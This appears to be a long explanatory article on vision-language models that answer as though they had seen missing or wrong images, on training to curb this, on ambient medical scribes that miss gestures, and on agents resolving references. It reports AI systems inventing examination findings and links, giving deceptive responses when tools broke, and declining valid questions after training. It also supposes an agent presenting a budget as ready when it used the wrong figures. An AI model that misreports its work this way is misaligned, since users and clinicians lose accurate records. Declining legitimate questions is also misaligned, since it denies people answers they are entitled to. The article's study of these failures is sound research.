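The API rates are more relevant to software that developers build on the API, such as a tool that sorts medical images or the assistant that writes up meetings. These developers have to add any protection themselves. Ordinary code can check whether a request contains an image before sending it, so they don't have to rely on the model to notice that one is missing. It is harder for code to detect that someone pointed at something, because a microphone doesn't record gestures.

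## Why do models answer as if they had seen the image, and can training stop it?

Code that checks for a missing image can't easily tell when someone has attached the wrong patient's X-ray. The model itself would have to flag the mismatch, and most models don't. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image and never shows it a question whose image is missing or wrong.

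### What a model loses by ignoring the image

In training, the model receives an image, a question and the correct answer. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. The loss is 0 bits if the probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 2 bits if it was 25%.

A model that ignores the image can still learn which answers usually go with which questions. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model of this kind has an average loss above the minimum by exactly

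*I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)*

where *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. *H(A|Q)* is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once you know the question, and *H(A|Q,V)* is what remains once you have also seen the image. The difference is the information that the image adds, on average, for somebody who already knows the question.

Suppose a training set contains 100 X-rays, each with the question "Is there a fracture?", and the answer is "yes" for 90 of them. The X-ray always shows the answer, so a model that reads it can reach a loss of 0. A model that ignores it does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 every time. Its loss is then 0.15 bits on each of the 90 and 3.32 bits on each of the other 10, an average of 0.47 bits. If the answer were "yes" for 99 of the 100, a model that ignores the X-rays could get its average loss down to 0.08 bits. But if the answer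 is a three-digit number on an invoice, and all 1,000 numbers are equally likely, a model that ignores the invoice has an average loss of about 10 bits. Training therefore rewards reading the invoice far more than reading the X-ray.

Real test questions also vary widely in how much they depend on the image. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. The images raised accuracy by 77 points on questions about scanned documents, but by only 1 point on a set of expert medical questions. Without images, the models said they couldn't answer 43 percent of the document questions and 3 percent of the medical ones. That fits the theory, but nearly all the document questions were open-ended and all the medical ones were multiple-choice. Within either format, there was almost no relationship between how much the images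 helped and how often the models said they couldn't answer. The models may simply object less when they have options to choose from.

The proof shows that the loss can't rule out a model that ignores images when they add little, but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that training produces such a model. A model could also read every image it receives and still invent one when there is none.

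### Filling in the likeliest image

In ordinary training data, every question comes with the image it is about, so the loss never depends on what the model does with a blank or unrelated image. Given a blank image, one model might decline to answer and another might describe a fracture, and both could have the same training loss.

The model still has to produce an answer. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that usually accompany such a question, giving more weight to the more likely ones. If 80 percent of the X-rays that come with "What type of fracture is visible?" show a broken rib, the model will probably answer "rib" when it has no X-ray. Images also tend to enter training sets because they show something noteworthy. This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so many serious diseases when Asadi and colleagues attached no images.

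The loss clearly doesn't depend on inputs that never occur in training. The averaging is an assumption, though, and the paper doesn't show it happening. OpenAI did include such inputs in GPT-5's training, by removing images from some tasks.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

Another explanation is that the tests developers use reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, declining is never the best choice, however uncertain the answer is. A model that has five options and no image can expect 0.2 points from picking at random, and gets none for asking where the image is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers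 who tune models to do well on such tests are in effect teaching them to guess.

Some indirect evidence suggests that exam-like questions make models more likely to answer as if they had seen the image. Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *VisionTrap*, asked models unanswerable questions about pictures, such as how Zeus generates electricity. GPT-4o declined 89 percent of the questions about well-known fictional figures when it had no answer options, and 57 percent when it had four. However, the prompt without options still required an option number, and the only one available meant "uncertain". LLaVA, a small model, also gave that number for 97 percent of answerable questions. The models had the pictures throughout, so these results are weak evidence about how models respond when pictures are missing.

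Ahmed and colleagues changed only the instructions. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer directly raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 44.7 to 89.9 percent. Telling it to rely on the visual evidence lowered the rate to 31.2 percent, although the same instruction had raised mirage rates in Asadi and colleagues' tests. Ahmed and colleagues used a much smaller model and a black picture instead of none, so it is unclear which result would hold in a given product.

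Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold and deduct points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 50 percent, a wrong answer loses one point, so a random guess among five options loses 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" is better. This should reduce ordinary guessing, but it doesn't solve the problem of mirages. In the fracture example, a model can be 90 percent sure of "yes" without seeing the X-ray, and it would still gain points on average by saying so. The patient wants to know what their own X-ray shows, so the answer needs evidence from that X-ray as well as confidence.

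The analysis fits missing referents even less well, because Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on context outside the prompt, such as misreading a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines. A wrong guess about what "this one" refers to in a meeting transcript is the same kind of error.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete tasks with missing content or disabled tools. In tests with broken browsing tools, GPT-5 gave deceptive responses 11 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for o3. The two models differ in other ways, so this training may not account for the whole improvement. The improvement also didn't last in every setting, as GPT-5.2's results on missing charts showed.

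### Can anyone tell from inside the model?

A model's internal state might show that something is wrong even if the model doesn't object. Researchers look for such signs with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

Ahmed and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any extra training. Given one valid and one invalid input, their best probe would correctly pick out the valid one about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. So the model has some information about whether the image is suitable, but often answers anyway, as Gemma did with the counting questions in OneScene-Bench. A third of the invalid images were plain black, which may have made them easier to distinguish from valid ones.

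In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of telling whether a model that has the image is actually using it. They ran two open-weight models with and without each image. An answer counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in nearly the same words both times, and as genuine if the model said it needed an image when it didn't have one. They trained probes on paraphrases of the same question that had led to different labels, to stop the probes from relying on the topic.

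Probes on the models' main internal state were correct up to 75 percent of the time on balanced test sets. A classifier that read only the text of the answers was correct 45 to 67 percent of the time, so the probes seem to pick up something beyond the wording. Another type of probe, which compared activations with and without the image, reached 98 percent. But it needs a second run without the image, and the labels come from comparing the same two kinds of run, so anyone who has done the second run could read its answer instead of using the probe.

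Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. Sometimes a model forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that, and sometimes it answers from the wording and ignores the visual side. The first cause resembles the filling-in account. If they are right, removing questions that models can answer from the text would help only with the second cause. They present the two-cause explanation as a hypothesis, because it rests mainly on probes working better for some benchmarks than for others.

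A simpler method is to ask the model whether it has what it needs. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, did this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from either the plot summary or the poster. It also had to say whether its input was sufficient and what it would answer if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing input and compared the model's new answer with what it had said before.

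In the median case, the models predicted they would change 9.6 percent of their answers about films and actually changed 70.1 percent. Across all four tasks, they underestimated how many answers would change in 78 of 80 settings, and in the other two no answers changed. The prompt may have encouraged low predictions, because it allowed models to repeat an answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that line for two of the models raised the median prediction for films from 10.3 to 32.0 percent, which is still far too low.

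The models rarely warned that their input was insufficient. In the median case, they had done so for only 13.9 percent of the film answers that later changed. Their warnings were right 77.6 percent of the time, not much higher than the share of all answers that changed, which was about 70 percent. Warnings were more informative on 55 driving questions, for which each model saw half of a car's camera views. They were nearly always right, and the models had flagged 58.6 percent of the answers that changed. Even so, a product that relies on the model to report a missing input would miss many cases.

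### How TIDE works

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy is a training method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). It has two stages, one for each of their claims.

The first stage teaches the model to match questions with images:

1. Take a question and five candidates: the right image, a wrong one from the same domain (another chest X-ray, say), a wrong one from a different domain, and the images that belong to two other questions.
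2. Score how closely each candidate's internal representation matches the question's.
3. Adjust the projector, the component that passes image information to the language model, so that the right image scores highest.

The second stage teaches the model when to decline. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times, with a different image and target each time:

1. With the right image, the target is the correct answer.
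2. With a black image, the target is "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank."
3. With a wrong image from the same domain, the target says that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
4. With a wrong image from another domain, the target is the same as for the same-domain image.

This stage trains only a small set of weights added to the language model. Each run took about 27 minutes on a workstation graphics card.

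Ahmed and colleagues give a theorem to support contrasting images, but it applies to a different contrast from the one in TIDE's first stage. The theorem's contrast compares how much each image raises the probability of the correct answer. A model that ignores images gives all five candidate images the same score, so it can do no better than chance. They prove that such a model can't minimise this contrastive loss combined with the ordinary one, provided that images carry some information about the answers. But when they trained a model with the theorem's contrast in a preliminary study, the mirage rate fell only from 75.9 to 71.8 percent. TIDE's first stage doesn't use the answers, and the paper doesn't claim that the theorem covers it.

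### What it achieved and what it cost

The main test had 1,000 new questions, each with the same four kinds of image. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models, some several times from different random starting points (seeds), which produced 15 trained versions. Mirage rates on the blank and wrong images ranged from 45.0 to 88.2 percent before training and from 2.9 to 18.1 percent afterwards. GPT-5.5 judged the answers using captions of the images. Human annotators were less strict, but in the sample they checked, the rate also fell, from 39.4 to 11.8 percent.

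The method also worked on material unlike its training data. When the researchers left one domain out of the second stage, the mirage rate on that domain averaged 9.0 percent, compared with 8.5 percent when they included every domain. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate fell from 38.0 to 5.2 percent.

The main drawback of the training is false abstention, where a model declines a question even though it has the right image. Across the four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained model declined between 3.5 and 25.0 percent of such questions, compared with 2.6 percent for the original model. A low mirage rate means little without the false abstention rate. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9 percent, came from a version of InternVL3-8B that declined 44.3 percent of valid questions and whose accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 percent.

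Developers can adjust the balance after training by making the first word of the refusal more or less likely. With one seed, this cut false abstention from 29.2 to 10.0 percent but raised the mirage rate from 6.0 to 10.3 percent. The models from the two seeds that the researchers adjusted differed mainly in how readily they refused, rather than in how well they could recognise a wrong image.

Other methods can lower the mirage rate without training. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate program that checks whether the image suits the question lowered the mirage rate to 6.0 percent with 25.8 percent false abstention, about as good as TIDE on both measures. But it gave fewer correct answers on valid images (38.4 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for TIDE) because it can only block the original model's answers. On most of the other models tested, TIDE had the lower mirage rate at the same level of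 false abstention. Instructing the original model to decline when necessary gave a mirage rate of 7.0 percent, but 38.0 percent false abstention.

All 15 trained versions come from open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, larger models had fewer mirages before TIDE, which cut the rate at 72 billion parameters from 28.1 to 10.1 percent. Outsiders can't train the leading commercial models this way because they don't have the weights.

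### Which parts of the training matter

To find out which training examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples. The table shows the mirage rate for each kind of invalid image and the rate of false abstention on valid images.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | False abstention |
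|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| All four, wrong images chosen at random | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

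Training only on the right images made the model answer almost everything, which supports the claim that ordinary training is part of the problem. The correct answers were also very short, so the model may have learned to reply in too few words to raise an objection.

The unanswerable questions in the last row had the same target refusal, but all their images were valid. This hardly helped, so a model has to be trained on invalid images, not just on the words of a refusal. Random invalid images worked just as well as carefully chosen ones.

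The first stage seems to contribute little. By itself, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0 to 72.6 percent. With one seed, the second stage alone gave almost exactly the same mirage rate as both stages together, and less false abstention. Running the stages in reverse order left the rate above 50 percent, because the first stage changed the image information that the model had learned to respond to. However, five of the 15 trained versions did better in that order. The experiments support the second of the paper's two explanations much more strongly, because showing the model the inputs that ordinary training leaves out helps most.

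### The wrong image of the right kind

Every trained version still had the most trouble with wrong images from the same domain. Averaged over the four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 73.9 to 0.4 percent on black images and from 23.7 to 3.5 percent on images from other domains, but only from 37.5 to 24.4 percent on same-domain images. A model can detect a black image without reading the question, but to reject the wrong chest X-ray it has to identify a detail in the question that doesn't match the image.

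Sometimes there may be no such detail. "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" makes sense for any chest X-ray, so if a hospital attaches another patient's X-ray, only a name or record number could reveal the mistake. People also found these cases difficult. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 answers when the image was a wrong one from the same domain, compared with 13 of 140 when it was black.

This also helps explain the false abstention. A model that can't tell the right X-ray from the wrong one can avoid mirages only by declining to answer about both. In the preliminary study, the domains with the most mirages on same-domain images also tended to have the most false abstention. Pathology and radiology were worst on both, and documents and photographs containing text were best.

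### Would the same training work for gestures?

TIDE relies on every question having a place for an image, where researchers can put the wrong one. A transcript has no such place for a pointing gesture. The nearest equivalent would be pairs of transcripts that contain the same words, such as "move this one before that one", where somebody has just named the two items in the first transcript but only pointed at them in the second. The training target for the second would be a clarification question or a gap mark.

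A model that has learned to decline questions about invalid images won't necessarily do the same for gestures or past conversations. Training on black images didn't help with wrong ones, and training on unanswerable questions helped little with either. Training on harder cases did help somewhat with easier ones. A model trained on right images and wrong ones from the same domain had a mirage rate of only 5.0 percent on images from other domains. But a missing gesture is probably a harder case than any of these.

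## What happens when a system hears the words but misses the gesture?

Ambient scribes are the best-documented products that regularly miss gestures. They record a medical consultation, usually as sound only, and draft the clinical note. Patients often point at themselves, and doctors examine them without saying much, so a sound recording can miss both. In a survey of 598 UK general practitioners cited in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), 40 percent said they were already using a scribe.

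### From the microphone to the note

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes how these products work. Each stage has access only to what the previous one produced:

1. A microphone, often in a phone or laptop, picks up the sound in the room, and the device converts it into digital data.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the data into a transcript and may label who said what.
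3. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note, following instructions about the format.
4. The doctor reviews the draft, corrects it and signs it.

Suppose a patient presses the inside of their left knee and says "it hurts here". The transcript can get all three words right, but the recording doesn't capture the location, so better speech recognition can't recover it. Unless somebody mentions the knee elsewhere in the conversation, the language model has to write the note without the location of the pain. The doctor saw where the patient pressed and can correct the note, but only after it's written.

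The format of the note can make the problem worse. Many notes have four sections: what the patient reports, what the doctor observes or measures, the doctor's assessment, and the plan. The note has a section for exam findings even when the doctor examines a knee almost in silence.

### What doctors find missing

Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in late 2024. They watched five of them with patients, had the other twelve walk through how they used their scribes, and interviewed all 17. Fourteen described notes that left out implicit information. One doctor has to ask patients who report pain "over here" to say where that is, "because the microphone doesn't understand".

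The figure of 14 covers more than gestures. One doctor had discussed weight loss and nutrition with a patient who had metastatic cancer, and the note didn't mention the cancer because neither of them had needed to say it. Others had trouble with "pertinent negatives", the signs a doctor looks for and doesn't find, which matter for the note but seldom come up in conversation. So the study shows that doctors often have trouble with unspoken information, but it doesn't show how often a gesture is the cause. Also, most of the 17 had used scribes for less than six months, and the products have probably changed since 2024.

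Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 12 Dutch general practitioners for 264 consultations before they started using a scribe and 271 afterwards. Almost all the doctors said the scribe didn't summarise the physical examination correctly, so they had to type that part themselves. The researchers attributed this to doctors not saying their findings aloud in enough detail.

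They also counted the clinical details in the final notes. Notes made with the scribe contained about 20 percent fewer examination findings and measurements, such as pulse and temperature, even after doctors had filled in missing details. Details of the treatment plan, which doctors normally explain to the patient, rose by about 18 percent. Van Linschoten and colleagues suggest that doctors put less effort into the examination section when the software has already written the rest. If that is right, having a doctor check the note doesn't fully make up for what the microphone misses.

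The count is limited because one researcher did all of it, knowing which period each note came from. It also can't distinguish a finding the doctor didn't write down from an examination the doctor didn't do.

### Left out, left vague or made up

A lost gesture can affect the note in three ways. For the patient with the painful knee, the draft could:

- leave the location out ("Patient reports pain")
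- keep the vague word ("Patient reports pain here")
- invent a location ("Patient reports pain in the right knee").

In most published audits, omissions are the most common kind of error. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial products with scripts based on 11 real consultations, which a researcher and a junior doctor read aloud. They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes, and 88 of the errors were omissions. One note described an ear examination without saying which ear. A lost gesture would produce this kind of note, but it probably wasn't the cause here because the readers were working from a script. The software may have dropped a spoken word.

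Biro and colleagues point out that omissions may be the hardest errors for doctors to catch. To notice one, the doctor has to remember what happened, possibly several patients later. An invented detail is on the page, where the doctor can recognise it as wrong.

There is very little evidence about vague words like "here". The closest example comes from Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. One complained that a draft might say "fractured wrist" without specifying exactly where. That isn't the same as writing "pain here", and the missing detail may have had nothing to do with a gesture. Perhaps "here" rarely appears in notes because the model rewrites speech as clinical prose. If so, that is unfortunate, because "pain here" would at least show the doctor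 that something was missing.

Wrong and invented details are less common than omissions but more often serious. For *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025), Draper, Cox and colleagues played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven AI scribes. Omissions made up 83.8 percent of the errors, statements that contradicted the recording 8.3 percent, and inventions 7.8 percent. One of the contradictions put a patient's pain in the wrong part of the body. Doctors rated 18.8 percent of the inventions at least 4 out of 5 for severity, compared with 5.3 percent of the omissions. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60 percent of the serious errors.

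### Do examinations attract the most inventions?

In an interview for *Eyes on the patient, not the screen* (Page, 2026), Brandon Hill, a machine learning scientist who works on AI in orthopaedics, said that the physical examination tends to produce the highest rate of invented content, presumably because doctors examine in silence and the AI scribe fills the gap. The article gives no data for this. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University quoted in The Hospitalist, likewise says that AI tends to fill gaps with plausible language.

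The best evidence for this explanation comes from telephone calls. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. A doctor can't carry out a physical examination by telephone, but two of the three products wrote one up for some telephone calls, presenting what the patient had said as the doctor's findings. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the rash, so a later reader would think a doctor had seen it.

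So a scribe can fill in the examination section even when the transcript makes clear that there was no examination. But this doesn't show that scribes invent more in that section than in other parts of the note. Fox and colleagues also found many errors in information about allergies and medication, and many invented patient identities, though they hadn't given the products any patient records, which would often supply the name. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general found inventions in nine of 20 scribes, including blood tests and referrals that nobody had mentioned, which belong in the treatment plan.

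Reports from users don't settle the question either. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47 percent of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including weights and blood pressures that nobody had discussed. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments from doctors in a large US hospital system, who complained of both missing and made-up examination findings. In the larger of the two datasets, though, only 55 of 470 doctors had written any comments, and their comments covered less than 1 percent of consultations. Hill's claim is plausible but unproven, and testing it would require counting the inventions in each section of a large set of notes.

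### Why the error counts miss lost gestures

Draper and colleagues checked each note against a transcript of the consultation. By that standard, "Patient reports pain" is a complete record of "it hurts here", because the transcript doesn't give the location either. This method can catch an invented location but not the omission of a gesture.

Doctors who were in the room can better judge what a draft leaves out. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had 31 doctors assess 356 drafts from their own consultations. They asked the doctors whether each draft left out anything they would have included, which could be something they saw but nobody mentioned. The doctors reported omissions in 18 percent of the drafts and inventions in 11.5 percent. The study doesn't report how many of the omissions were things nobody had said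 aloud.

| Audit | What reviewers compared the notes with | Omissions as a share of all errors | Notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | The scripted conversation they had just acted out | 69% | Not reported |
| Draper and colleagues | A transcript | 83.8% | Not reported |
| Fox and colleagues | A transcript | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Their own memory of the consultation | 45% | 18% |

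The shares of errors vary too much to support many conclusions about scribes in general. They vary partly because some reviewers were stricter than others. Fox and colleagues used AI models as reviewers and gave one of them the same possible errors twice. It confirmed 9.3 percent of them when told to reject any error it could reasonably dispute, and 79.0 percent when given a more lenient instruction.

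Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, use a method that comes closer to measuring what the microphone misses. They split the therapists' own notes from 45 rehabilitation sessions into individual claims and had five judges decide whether the transcript supported each one. If a therapist wrote that a patient leaned to the left while standing, and nobody said so, a scribe with only the audio would have had no evidence for it. The unsupported claims would give an upper limit on how much of the notes depended on gestures and other things the therapists saw. The true figure would be lower, because some of those claims could come from the patient's records or the therapist's reasoning.

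### Saying it aloud

Some doctors get around the problem by putting the gesture into words. Ten of the 30 clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed said they state the side and location when a patient points, for example, "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm". Some doctors also announce each step of an examination and what they find. Lawyers similarly describe gestures aloud for the court record.

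Narrating like this is extra work because the doctor has to notice the gesture, remember that the microphone can't pick it up, and describe it while examining the patient. Doctors in Toronto said they spoke more slowly and in more detail than the note required. One joked that patients "think I'm a little crazy" for answering "it hurts here" with the name of the body part. A doctor quoted in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* found narrating the examination "a little bit awkward", and Medical Economics reports that some doctors have declined to use scribes partly for this reason.

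Some findings are better left unsaid in front of the patient. In KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, the surgeon Genevieve Melton-Meaux argues that narrating an uncomfortable examination can frighten patients, and prefers to record the findings afterwards. One of the Toronto doctors told a patient she had a lump that needed investigating, but waited until after the visit to write that the lump was fixed to the chest and concerning. Guo and colleagues say that medical terms spoken so the software can record them may also confuse patients, especially those with limited English.

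But ten of the 17 Toronto doctors said that using a scribe helped patients understand what was going on, because the doctors explained more aloud. Dina Capalongo, a doctor interviewed by KFF Health News, now tells patients when she listens to the artery in their neck and hears no murmur. Patients have told her that they never knew why doctors listened there. The benefit is believable, but the evidence comes from doctors, and Huang and colleagues didn't interview patients. Van Linschoten and colleagues did survey patients and found no difference in how they rated communication. But this was a weak test of narration, because the Dutch doctors often didn't describe their findings in enough detail.

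Most of the Toronto doctors preferred to talk naturally and correct the note later, so they type less during the visit but have to remember more after it. Patients also do extra work when a doctor coaches them to say where "here" is. A human scribe could have looked at where the patient was pointing or asked which knee they meant.

Doctors have a strong reason to do this work because they are responsible for the notes they sign. Someone who says "move this one" in a meeting may never read the action items, and has less reason to describe the slide for software that nobody else in the room needs.

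Instead of narrating, clinicians can fill in a template for the examination, which Peter Schilling, an orthopaedic surgeon whom Page also interviewed, suggests may be quicker and more accurate. Developers can also give the scribe a camera, as in the trial reported in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*.

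## What happens when the referent is in an earlier conversation, a file or another system?

An AI system can often look up a referent that is in an earlier conversation, a file or another system, whereas no software can recover a pointing gesture that nobody filmed. For example, an assistant writing action items doesn't have notes on what the team agreed on Tuesday, but somebody may have taken some, and the assistant could perhaps find them.

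### How earlier material drops out

A language model doesn't retain a conversation by itself. Each time the user sends a message, the chat software normally resends the earlier messages with it, so what the model can refer back to depends on what the software includes.

A new session usually starts with no record of earlier ones unless the product has a memory feature. If a user then asks for changes to "the plan from yesterday", the model doesn't have access to that plan. The user may not expect this, because the assistant looks the same as it did yesterday.

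Long sessions cause trouble too, because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the software has to drop or shorten something. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. If a developer then writes "don't break it the way you did last time", the summary may show that something broke but not what.

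People sometimes refer to messages from far back in their history with an AI system. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to for company. When a message depended on something outside the current thread, the furthest message it needed was typically 2,157 messages back. A history cut to the most recent 8,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words) would have included the needed message only 10.9 percent of the time, and one cut to 128,000 tokens would have included it 45.3 percent of the time.

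Some developers drop earlier messages on purpose, because models tend to build on their own mistakes even after the user has corrected them. One method deletes all the model's messages and keeps only the user's. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) explains that the model can do better without its old answers if the user's messages contain the whole task. But if the user writes "sharpen sentence 2", the sentence is in a draft that the software has deleted. On a set of telecoms tasks that required tools, deleting the model's messages cut the success rate to 0 percent for every model tested, because only those messages contained the results of its tool calls.

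The paper proposes a gentler method, which rebuilds the conversation from the user's messages and a restatement of the earlier work that seems correct. This method avoided the collapse on the telecoms tasks but scored 7 to 12 points lower than keeping the full conversation. With only three runs, that difference could be due to chance.

A similar loss can occur when one agent hands a task to another, because the second agent may receive only what the first one writes for it. Suppose an agent helps a user choose between two versions of a report, then tells a second agent to "check the figures in the final version". The second agent finds both versions in the folder and can't tell which is final. The rebuilding experiments offer some indirect evidence that this could be a problem. When the researchers planted correct facts in a conversation, most of those facts were lost in the rebuild. A hand-off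 relies on the same kind of restatement, although a careful first agent might write a better one.

### Images that don't come back

Images can also disappear partway through a conversation. Two user bug reports about Pickaxe, a platform for building chatbots, show what can happen but not how often. In *Asking for the user to reupload screenshots bug*, a user called femalenatured described a chatbot that analysed some screenshots correctly but, when asked to look at them again, replied that it had no screenshots.

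The post quotes Claude's explanation of the problem, which was that Pickaxe did not resend old images on later turns, but Claude may not have been able to inspect Pickaxe's software. The person who replied for Pickaxe found that a different model recalled the images consistently, and that changing the limits on how much text the chatbot receives helped a little. These results suggest that the platform could resend images and that it may have been shortening the conversation history.

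The same user's *BUG* report is about an image attached to the first message of a new chat. The chatbot received the text but said there was no image. Pickaxe's engineers later found a fault in how the platform sent the image's web address and said they had fixed it.

In both reports, the chatbot admitted that it had no image instead of producing a mirage. But people are more likely to report a bug when the chatbot tells them something is missing, because someone whose chatbot invented the contents of a screenshot might never find out. According to the quoted explanation, the user had also added a rule against claiming that there was no screenshot. A chatbot that obeyed this rule without an image could easily have made something up.

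### Looking it up

One remedy for lost history is to keep the original record and let the model search it. OpenAI has added this to Codex as an experimental feature, which lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes during a session and search earlier messages and tool results that the notes don't cover. When the developer mentions "last time", the model can search for the relevant detail even if a summary left it out.

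Finding something in another system can be harder, because the agent has to work out what to search for and which result the speaker meant. *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) tests this with 400 excerpts from real chats between software developers. In each excerpt, one message refers indirectly to an issue (a reported problem or request), a commit (a saved change to the code) or a pull request (a proposed change) on GitHub, a site where developers store code and track work. The agent has 22 tools that can search and read GitHub but not change anything, and it can make about ten calls to them before it has to name the exact item.

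One excerpt comes from a chat about MonoGame, a framework for making video games. A developer links to issue 6045 and asks when somebody will fix it. Another developer can't reproduce the problem at first, then realises that it only lasts for a single frame, and soon afterwards writes, "I just put up a PR for that". "PR" means pull request, but this developer had opened many of them, several at around the same time. An agent could find the right one like this:

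1. Open issue 6045, which is about the game being a frame late in tracking the mouse.
2. List the pull requests that this developer opened at around the time of the message.
3. Read the likely ones and look for a change to mouse tracking.
4. Submit the pull request titled "[SDL] Optimize mouse position tracking (fixes #6045)".

The issue number in the title makes this answer easy to confirm. Other excerpts give the agent much less information. In one, a developer mentions only "that issue he opened", and nobody in the chat describes the problem.

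The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the right item 67.0 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, found it 63.25 percent of the time. These models are all older than GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may well do better.

On 280 of the excerpts, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 23.2 percent with one tool call to 73.9 percent with sixteen. The model failed more often at finding the right item than at choosing it once found. In 70.5 percent of its failures on the full set, the right item never appeared in its search results. When the right item did appear, the model chose it 87.0 percent of the time.

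A simple check against clues in the chat would catch some of the mistakes. If a developer mentions "the issue I opened", the answer can't be an issue that somebody else opened. Fuchs and colleagues compared the submitted items with such clues, including dates and the type of item, and found that 36.9 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers contradicted at least one.

### When there is nothing to find

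Every excerpt in this benchmark has an answer the agent can find. The researchers started with messages that contained a direct link to GitHub and had a language model replace the link with a phrase such as "the ticket I opened". They then removed excerpts that didn't identify the item well enough or that fitted another item equally well. This makes the scoring fair, but the 67.0 percent therefore doesn't measure whether an agent stops when nothing matches.

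That filtering removed about 600 of 2,600 excerpts. The rejected ones could be the start of a useful second test, in which the right response is often to say that the reference can't be resolved.

The paper's appendix gives some idea of what agents do when a search fails. With ten calls, Gemini 3 Flash submitted an answer for every excerpt. It named a real but wrong item 26.2 percent of the time, and 6.5 percent of its answers were links to items that don't exist. With one call, when it had little chance to search, it usually guessed. It left 2.2 percent of the excerpts unanswered and invented 20.8 percent of its links.

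The wrong but real items are probably the bigger problem in practice, because an invented link leads to an error page, while a link to the wrong pull request opens normally and may look plausible. GLM-5.1 gave no answer for 10.2 percent of the excerpts, but this isn't clear evidence of better judgement because the count doesn't separate decisions to stop from running out of calls. The agents also had to rate their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. Comparing those ratings with the results would show whether they gave lower ratings to their wrong answers.

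An agent that doesn't find what it needs should also tell the user. Suppose someone asks for a budget based on "the spreadsheet Anna sent", and the agent can't find the spreadsheet. If it uses last year's figures and reports that the budget is ready, the user has no reason to check the figures.

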